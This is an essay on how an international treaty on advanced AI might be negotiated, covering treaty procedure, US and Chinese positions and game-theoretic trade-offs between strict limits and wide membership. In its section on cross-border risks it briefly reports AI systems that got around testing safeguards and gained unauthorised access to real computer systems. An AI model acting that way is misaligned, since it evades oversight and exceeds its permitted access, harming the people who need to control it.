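# Negotiating an International Treaty on Advanced AI: Technical Advice, Wide Membership and Strict Limits

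## What would a treaty on advanced AI be, and how is any treaty negotiated?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them in international law. A treaty on advanced AI would give states legal duties concerning the most capable AI systems, such as testing them, reporting accidents, staying below some limit, or not building certain systems at all. No such treaty exists. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit what anyone may build.

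Ministers have nevertheless raised the idea in speeches. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that states should consider a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves specific duties to later agreements (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Two months later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

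### Advanced AI and the risks that cross borders

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, from writing software to analysing images. The most capable systems keep changing, so any list of them soon goes out of date. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, accept this and define frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for size or training compute. A treaty needs a more definite test, because governments have to be able to tell whether it covers a given model. The proposal in *New AI safety treaty paper out* therefore starts from a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of calculations used to train a model.

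Misuse is the easiest of the risks to picture. Someone uses a model to help make a weapon or break into a network, and the victim may live in a different country from both the user and the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

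There is more dispute about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, point to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July that science cannot currently guarantee that ever more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is a much weaker claim than a prediction of disaster. Qiao and colleagues think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not well enough understood. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the same UN panel, has said that "investing in fear is not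 that helpful", as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

The third risk is a race among companies and countries. One that pauses to test its models may lose ground to one that does not, so each tests less than it would if it could count on the others to test too. Guterres warned against this "race to the bottom on AI safety", as AsiaOne quoted him in *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). Of the three risks, this one is the most direct reason for a treaty. A government that hosts a developer could in principle deal with misuse and loss of control through its own laws, but fear of falling behind gives it a reason not to.

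### Would national law and competition be enough?

Opponents of a treaty can reply that national law and market competition suffice. Training a frontier model takes large data centres and a company with staff and bank accounts, all within reach of some country's regulators. A government with a big market can also set terms for foreign firms that want to sell there. Customers abandon products that wreck their systems, and liability law makes firms pay for the damage they do. On this view, a treaty adds little safety and much delay, and it may hold back careful countries while the rest carry on. It may also lock in a remedy that does not work. Bengio and colleagues agree that policymakers who act too early can entrench ineffective measures, but add that those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They call this the "evidence dilemma". Some lawyers have different doubts, and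 *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) opens by asking whether states should use international law for AI at all.

Relying on markets is a problem because they discipline a firm for harm to its customers, whereas an epidemic that began with a misused model would fall mostly on people who had never bought anything from the developer, and no firm could pay for it afterwards. Some AI firms do not trust competition to solve this either. In September 2026 the heads of major AI firms asked the UN for rules on the technology they build, according to an Associated Press story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). A post on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog argues that national rules and voluntary company commitments leave a gap that no single state or industry group can close.

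The dispute is largely over two factual questions: how much of the harm would fall outside the country that hosts the developer, and how much a country loses to its rivals if it regulates alone. If both amounts are small, national law is enough. Neither question is settled, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its *Preliminary Report* that governments that wait for firm proof may get it only after the chance to act has gone.

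### Treaties, declarations and voluntary commitments

Whether a document binds states depends on whether they meant to create legal duties, not on its title. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies how states make and leave treaties, applies to any written agreement between states under international law, whatever its name. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives two declarations as examples. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, whereas governments used the same word for the 1992 Rio Declaration because they wanted only to state aspirations.

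The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of November 2026, as published by the Government of the Netherlands (2026), is of the second kind. The leaders of nine countries signed it, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers commit to disclose known risks, to keep the means of shutting down models within their control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The text has no clause on ratification or entry into force, and no procedure for dealing with a signatory that breaks its commitments.

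Press reports can make a proposal sound more binding than it is. Garekar described the September leaders' statement as a call for binding international oversight. Leaders of twenty countries and the President of the European Commission had signed the statement when it came out. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution", which falls well short of binding oversight.

Voluntary commitments are looser still, since a company may make and rewrite them alone. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such documents in 2025, and add that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. Declarations and voluntary commitments do have advantages. They take weeks or months, and companies can sign them. A company cannot join an ordinary treaty between states. The treaty reaches it indirectly, through the laws that member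 states pass to carry out their duties. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform those duties.

### From first talks to withdrawal

Treaty talks begin before there is a draft text. Since 2023 governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in India, and the UN scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 in Geneva. Governments take on no legal duties at such meetings, but their delegates learn which positions others won't give up, agree on some common terms and look for allies.

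To go further, states need a mandate, a formal decision to negotiate that may come from the UN General Assembly, the members of an existing treaty or a group of willing governments. A mandate usually fixes the subject and the forum, often a deadline, and sometimes whether the result will bind, so delegations can fight over it as hard as over the treaty. This stage can last for years. States began discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, at the UN in Geneva in 2014. Twelve years later, in September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to open negotiations on a binding instrument at a weapons conference that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute, an advocacy group, had co-sponsored the forum where they spoke.

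A chair or a group of states then circulates a first draft, and delegations propose changes. Disputed wording stays in the text inside square brackets, often with the rival versions side by side, such as "shall" next to "should" or three different compute thresholds in a row. Much of the negotiation consists of removing these brackets. Small working groups settle the easy disputes, and ministers may have to trade concessions on the last few in the final days. People outside government also write drafts. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, sets out provisions to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. Its drafters, who say they are not versed in international law, offer it as an illustration and expect that states would spread its contents over several treaties.

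Adoption fixes the form and content of the text. By default, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every state that took part in the drafting. At an international conference, however, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A conference can choose consensus, which lets any participating state block the text by objecting. A state outvoted under the two-thirds rule can still decline to join the treaty.

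After adoption, the treaty opens for signature, usually for a set period, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. For most large treaties, signing does not yet make the duties binding, but the state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A government that signed a ban on very large training runs and then rushed one through before the ban took effect might well breach that obligation.

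A state that has signed a treaty accepts it as binding by ratifying it. The gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that did not sign can normally join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. When ratifying or acceding, a state may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes certain provisions for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

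A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force. Negotiators commonly require a set number of ratifications first, and the United Nations guide notes that they sometimes also require ratification by a certain category of states. In an AI treaty, that category could be the states that host frontier developers. This requirement would keep other members from being bound while the main developers remained free, but it would also give each host state a veto over the treaty's entry into force. The wait can be long either way. States concluded the Vienna Convention in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980, a gap more than twice as long as the four years ChatGPT has existed. If the matter is urgent, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while ratifications come in.

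Amendment is awkward for a technology that changes this fast. Unless the treaty sets a different rule, an amendment binds only the members that accept it, so a vote to lower a compute threshold could leave some members under the new threshold and others under the old one. One way around this problem is a protocol, a later treaty that adds specific duties to a framework convention and that each state decides separately whether to ratify. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was added to a 1985 framework convention.

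A member may withdraw on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the other members agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only where the parties intended it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then with at least twelve months' notice. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. Members of an AI treaty would find it hard to argue that rapid progress in AI was unforeseen.

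### Stringency and participation

Stringency and participation help in judging what a treaty achieves. Stringency is how much the treaty changes what its members do compared with what they would do without it. A severely worded treaty has no stringency if it only describes what members already do. Participation is how many states join and how much of the regulated activity they account for. A treaty limiting AI development could have a hundred members and still have very little meaningful participation if none of them had a frontier developer.

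Negotiators may have to trade strict limits for wide membership, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that does not consent to it. Each added demand makes joining less attractive, especially to the states that would have to change most, which in this case are the ones with frontier developers. Inspection is a further deterrent, and *Treaty-Following AI* lists the intrusiveness of monitoring among the hurdles that agreements on advanced AI would face. Suppose that a strict treaty halves the number of dangerous training runs in countries with a fifth of the world's total, which removes a tenth of all such runs. A mild treaty that cuts them by a tenth in every country removes just as many. The strict treaty also leaves outsiders free to expand and to free-ride, meaning that they benefit from the members' restraint without exercising any. The mild one may be too weak to prevent the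 kind of accident that prompted the talks. An optional protocol eases the choice by letting willing members take on further duties among themselves, in what the United Nations guide calls a "two-tier system", but the state whose conduct most needs to change may well stay on the lower tier. Whether the trade-off is unavoidable is a question for the theory of international agreements.

How hard the trade is depends partly on three choices about how to design the talks. The first is who supplies the facts. Delegates cannot bargain over a threshold if they disagree about what a model above it can do, and the companies they would be regulating hold much of that knowledge. The second is who takes part. A small group of powers may agree sooner, but a large assembly may have a better claim to speak for the people at risk. The third is how much negotiators ask of members at the start, from an immediate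 halt to a bare framework that they mean to fill in later.

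## Who would have to agree, and what do they want?

A treaty on advanced AI would need both the United States and China, because companies in those two countries train nearly all of the most capable models. If only one of them joined, its developers would hold back while their main rivals carried on. A few other governments matter because they host the makers of advanced chips or of the machines that produce those chips. Most others could stay outside the treaty without much effect on how the technology develops.

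### Where the models, computing power and chips are

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the strongest public models. Their closest foreign rivals are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European. Many of those models were well below the frontier, so the count is only a rough guide to who leads.

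Computing power was even more lopsided. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Their data covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and companies have built a great deal since, so the present shares may differ. The shares also don't show who uses the machines, because Chinese firms can rent chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals too, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

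If a treaty relied on tracking chips to check who was training which AI systems, it would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs in California. TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch firm and the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

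Taiwan poses a legal problem as well as an industrial one. China claims the island, most states do not recognise it, and it has no seat at the UN, so it could not simply sign a UN treaty. Trade negotiators avoided this problem in 2002, when Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". An AI treaty might use a similar arrangement, if China agreed.

The United States already uses limits on chip exports as a partial substitute for China's consent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. He also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as a success. If China makes enough good chips itself, export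 limits will lose much of their force, and it will be harder to restrain Chinese developers without China's signature.

### The United States: guardrails, but not global ones

President Donald Trump's tone on AI changed a good deal in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Ten days later, before talks with Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any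 form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

These remarks are more consistent than they first appear, because a president can accept guardrails set by American companies or American law and still refuse rules that other governments help to write. In September Trump had a group of technology executives sign an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In Shenzhen he objected specifically to global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made a similar objection a year earlier, when he told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

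The stated reason is the race with China. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using. By this argument, a limit that slows American developers makes the United States less safe unless China slows down too and Washington can check that it has. That rules out a treaty that relies on trust, and probably one that lets China catch up, but not every treaty.

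The US Senate would also have to agree, because the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent before the president can ratify a treaty. A later president who wanted an AI treaty would still need those votes, and just over a third of the senators present could block it.

### China: UN rules and open supply chains

China has published far more in support of international rules. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, proposes testing systems according to their level of risk, and calls for developers to keep AI under human control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Xi repeated the point about human control in person at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November.

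The 2023 document also opposes exclusive groups and barriers in the AI supply chain, which in practice means American export controls. China still holds this position. On 16 November 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles in the field, according to the China News Service report *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

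It is hard to tell from this how much restraint China would accept. Neither the 2023 initiative nor Li's proposal sets a ceiling on what Chinese developers may train. China also gives up little by supporting UN rules while the United States refuses them, and because it is behind in chips, it gains from any rule that opens up supply. Trump has claimed that China, like him, wants to leave things as they are. Xi's public remarks do not support that claim, though Xi may have been franker in private. A concrete American offer to limit both countries' developers would test China's position, but Washington has not publicly made one.

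### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue on it during trade talks in New York in September 2026, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by China's state broadcaster (央视新闻). Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month, and each side published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Both governments commit to a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by or in November, and to a channel for telling each other about incidents.

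The main difference is that the White House text refers to "Super Intelligence", or SI, and the Chinese text to AI. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty, where the duties would cover only the systems that fit the definition.

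The channel is also vaguely defined. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what one side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, nearly two months later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

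Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether their officials held the round of dialogue promised for that month. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged closer communication on AI safety risks, but it mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Neither does the AsiaOne story, in which Bessent lists the trip's achievements.

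The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. At one point he spoke of "any military decisions", and at another of no "major military operation" starting without a human being involved. The second version is much narrower, since it could allow a single drone to choose its own target. China's published account of the meeting contains only the general line about human control and does not mention military decisions, so Bessent is the only public source for this agreement. By contrast, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the point in their summaries.

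These small steps may still matter. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, as saying after the September summit that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy alone could. Officials who already exchange test methods would also have a head start in any treaty talks. But the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks too. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

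### The Call for Control and the UN's one-year deadline

Countries without frontier developers of their own have asked for more. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland and Norway promoted in September, contains three requests, as the President of the Republic of Finland published it:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
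2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, meaning set levels of what a model can do in tests.

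None of the three would limit what anyone may build. Even the capability thresholds would only trigger a meeting, and the text leaves open what the states would do afterward.

Twelve of the 20 original signatory countries are European, counting Türkiye: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain and Türkiye. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were not original signatories, although the statement stayed open for others to join. Of the places that dominate chip-making, only the Netherlands was an original signatory.

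Singapore and the Emirates are the most interesting signatories, because both are building AI industries. In 2025 the Emirates announced plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Their signatures are evidence that a government can want AI growth and still support mandatory testing and a UN institution. They are weaker evidence of support for limits, because the statement does not include any. A country that hosts data centres but trains few frontier models would also bear little of the cost of testing them.

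On 23 November, Guterres called for an AI risk management framework within a year, at a summit in Barbados whose declaration was mostly about AI capacity for poorer countries. He suggested that agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements could be a starting point, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility.

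Guterres did not use the word "treaty" in this call. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in the same speech he asked for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons but only a "multilateral framework" for AI risk. He may have judged that a binding text on frontier AI could not attract the leading powers within a year. The UN's Global Dialogue was not intended to produce a treaty either, according to GDN Online. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

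### Which positions fit together

All the parties here say they want AI to stay under human control. Bessent speaks of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", which is close to Xi's wording and to that of the September statement. Negotiators could easily put such a sentence in a preamble, but it would bind nobody until they agreed what a developer has to do, or stop doing, to keep control.

Incident reporting is a more useful area of agreement. The United States and China have agreed to alert each other, while Guterres and the September signatories want the information shared more widely. A treaty could extend this arrangement to other governments, although American and Chinese officials may be reluctant to tell dozens of states about their own companies' failures.

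The parties' positions on testing before release are compatible up to a point. The United States is willing to exchange methods with China, and China favoured testing in its 2023 initiative. But the September signatories want testing to be mandatory and evaluators to be independent. Trump might accept tests that American companies choose to run or that Congress requires, but an international duty to run them is much closer to what he rejected in Shenzhen.

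The positions on a new institution conflict. China and the September signatories are open to one through the UN, and Guterres wants independent oversight, while the United States opposes global regulation. The United States might accept a body that only collected reports and compared test methods, but it would not accept one that set binding standards and inspected laboratories, at least under the present administration.

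Chips divide the two powers more directly. China wants an open supply chain, and the United States is tightening its controls. Washington could ease the controls in return for limits that it could verify, but Bessent presents the controls as protection for the American lead, not as something to trade.

That lead is also the hardest thing to reconcile with strict limits. If a treaty froze training at today's level, it would preserve the American advantage, and China would have little reason to sign. If it let China catch up before the limit took effect, the United States would give up what its officials call its best defence. Either government might still accept the loss if it came to fear the technology more than it feared its rival, but in November 2026 neither was saying publicly that it did.

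## Does a treaty that more countries join have to be weaker?

The argument that wider membership weakens a treaty starts from the need for consent, since each additional state may accept only a weaker treaty. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave this reasoning its best-known form in 1980, as the "law of the least ambitious program". In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz set out its three assumptions: states decide by unanimity, judge each proposal by the consequences they expect from it, and care only about their own gains and losses. Under these assumptions, if no state is offered favours outside the treaty in return for its support, states can agree on no more than the least enthusiastic of them will accept.

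Suppose the lowest caps on training runs that three governments would accept are 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 operations. A treaty among all three would need a cap of at least 10^28. The first two could agree on 10^27 without the third, but then the third would have no cap.

Underdal later narrowed the law to pivotal parties, meaning those without which the agreement would be pointless. A reluctant country with no frontier developers and no part in the chip industry could not hold the rest back, because they could go ahead without it. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, therefore concluded that negotiators should include only the most important countries. This is of limited help for AI, because the United States is pivotal by any measure and is currently among the least enthusiastic countries.

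The law has exceptions. Hovi and Sprinz describe how other members of the European Community isolated Britain in the 1980s, when it resisted limits on pollution from large power plants, by compensating its former allies. Britain gave in, although it had a veto. They also point out that adopting a measure can shift the advantage of the veto from its opponents to its supporters. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could block their removal. An AI limit with no expiry date might similarly let the keenest member stop the others from loosening it. A reluctant government would foresee this and might refuse the limit for that reason. It could also withdraw later, which a country under Security Council sanctions cannot do.

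### Why members stay or leave

Underdal's law concerns what states will sign, while the economist Scott Barrett asked what keeps them in afterwards. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he started from the fact that no third party can enforce such treaties. They therefore have to be self-enforcing, which means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In both of his models, such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. In a later book, *Environment and Statecraft*, he added that a few treaties succeed but most fail to change states' behaviour appreciably.

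Instead of accepting a strict treaty with very few members, countries could deliberately aim for less than the best they could achieve together. Finus and Maus examined this option in *Modesty may pay!*. A small example loosely based on their model shows how it works.

In a simple model, ten identical countries each choose a level of restraint, q. Each unit of restraint gives every country a benefit of 1, whoever exercises it. The country exercising restraint of q bears a loss of q²/2, so each further unit adds a larger loss than the last. A country acting alone stops at q = 1, because beyond that point it loses more from further restraint than it gains. If all ten act alone, total restraint is 10 and each country's net benefit is 10 − 1/2 = 9.5. Together they would do best at q = 10 each, because every unit benefits all ten. Total restraint would then be 100, and each country's net benefit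 would be 100 − 50 = 50.

If one country leaves the full agreement, the other nine each drop from 10 to 9 because they have one fewer member to consider, and the leaver goes back to 1. The leaver ends up with 81.5 instead of 50, and any other member would gain the same amount by being the one to leave.

More generally, a unit of restraint is worth k to the members of a treaty of size k taken together, so the best level for the group is k each. Let a be the treaty's ambition, the share of that best level which members actually carry out. Each then does a·k. A member who stays enjoys a total of ak² + (10 − k) and pays a²k²/2. If it leaves, the remaining members do a(k − 1) each, the total is a(k − 1)² + (11 − k), and the leaver pays 1/2. Subtracting one payoff from the other shows that staying pays as long as

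a(2k − 1) − 1/2 − a²k²/2 ≥ 0.

The first term is the restraint lost when a member leaves the treaty, which includes that member's own share and a little from each remaining member, since they relax their limits. It grows roughly in proportion to k. The last term is what the member gives up by restraining itself, and it grows with the square of k. In a strict treaty, the last term exceeds the first almost as soon as k starts to rise.

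| Treaty | Members who stay | Restraint by each member | Total restraint | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| Ambition 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Ambition 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 22 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Ambition 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.9 | – |
| Full cooperation (members would leave) | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

The widest treaty in the table is not weaker in the ordinary sense, since each of its ten members exercises slightly more restraint than each of the three members of the strictest treaty. It is modest only compared with what ten countries could achieve if none of them were tempted to leave. By that measure it is very modest, with a total of 35 out of a possible 100.

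Lowering a treaty's ambition also helps only up to a point. At an ambition of 0.36 the tenth country leaves and the total falls to about 30. At 0.2 all ten stay comfortably, but the total is only 20, below what six countries achieve at 0.5. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004), an earlier version of the work, reached the same conclusion for two particular forms of the payoffs, finding that ambition should be lowered only until participation is as wide as it can get. Finus could not prove this for payoffs in general. If no treaty exists at the start, countries might settle on a modest one that does worse than the strict one would have.

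Slightly weakening an existing treaty may attract no new members. A country outside the strict three-member treaty gets a payoff of 15.5 for doing almost nothing. At an ambition of 0.79, a treaty of four would hold together, but the fourth country would get only about 13.6 by joining, so it stays out. Finus calculated that ambition would have to fall to 0.65, with five members, before an outsider gained by joining. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models agreements over time and also favours modest ones. In that model, broad, shallow agreements don't last as long as narrow, deep ones, but they leave countries better off.

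Getting much above 35 requires some penalty for leaving. In the example, a country gains 31.5 by leaving full cooperation, so a penalty larger than that would keep it in. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, and considered using trade restrictions to do so. He worried that restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy.

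Members could instead agree that the whole treaty lapses if anyone leaves, but this threat would be hard to believe. If countries did believe it, all ten would stay, because each would get 50 by staying and 9.5 by leaving. Once a country had left, however, the other nine would get 41.5 each by carrying on without it and 9.5 each by letting the treaty lapse. A country thinking of leaving could therefore expect the others to carry on.

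### Why a good record of compliance can mislead

States mostly keep their treaties, even though free-riding is tempting and those that break them face little punishment. Some scholars of international law took this record as evidence that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the record but rejected that conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds few, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras now play easier pieces. States likewise choose what their treaties require, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that the treaties require little.

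Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, which is roughly its stringency. Much of the arms control of the Cold War was shallow by this measure, and so easy to comply with. The first SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at about the number the two sides already had or were building. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

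They also worked out how much punishment deeper treaties would need. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

The history of oil pollution fits this account. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Then they required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports gained the power to detain or turn away ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The penalty was not the only reason, because inspectors could also check a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean.

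The later agreements on intermediate-range missiles and strategic weapons are harder to reconcile with the claim by Downs and colleagues that deep treaties need enforcement, because they made deep cuts without provisions for it. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was coming to an end, so the cuts shouldn't be measured against what that system would have built. This reply has some merit, but it makes their claim difficult to refute, because someone can always attribute a deep treaty without enforcement to a change in what the parties wanted.

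An AI treaty could have a perfect compliance record if it only required safety frameworks from companies that already publish them, since those companies wouldn't have to change anything.

Downs and colleagues suggest that a small club of committed states might be able to set deeper duties and enforce them. But they answer "We do not know" to the question of whether states must sometimes choose between deep duties and wide membership.

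### When one developer can cause the harm

Everything in the table depends on the assumption that restraint by different countries can be added together. This is often a fair assumption for pollution, since cutting a tonne does as much good whichever country does it, but it may be a poor one for AI.

Suppose that each unrestrained developer independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. With ten developers, the overall risk is about 40%, and a treaty that fully restrains nine of them cuts it to 5%. The number of restrained developers is then a reasonable guide to the treaty's benefit. But if each developer's chance is 90%, restraining nine of the ten only cuts the risk from near certainty to 90%, and almost all of the benefit comes from the last one to join. Releasing a dangerous model online for anyone to download is closer to the second case, because a single release would be enough.

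The incentives also change. Suppose that catastrophe follows unless all ten countries exercise restraint of at least 5, and that restraint has no other benefit. The self-enforcing treaties in the table have totals from 16 to 35, but none would prevent the catastrophe because no member goes beyond 3.5. A far stricter treaty could now be self-enforcing, however. If the other nine countries are at 5, the tenth cannot free-ride on them, because its departure would cause the catastrophe. It gives up 12.5 by exercising restraint of 5, so it stays if it thinks it would lose more than that in the catastrophe.

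But all ten governments have to believe the danger is that great. If one believes it is smaller, it refuses, and then the other nine have no reason to accept the limits either. This is a severe form of Underdal's law, in which the most sceptical government hosting a frontier developer determines how strict the limits are for everyone. There is then little choice to make between strict limits and wide membership, because a treaty that lacks either one fails. The treaty has to include every country where someone could build the dangerous system, but it doesn't need the others.

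### When restraint depends on what a rival does

Barrett (1999) analyzed only problems that at least partly resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Relations between the leading AI powers may instead be an assurance game, in which each would gladly hold back if it were sure the other would too, and would race only for fear of being left behind.

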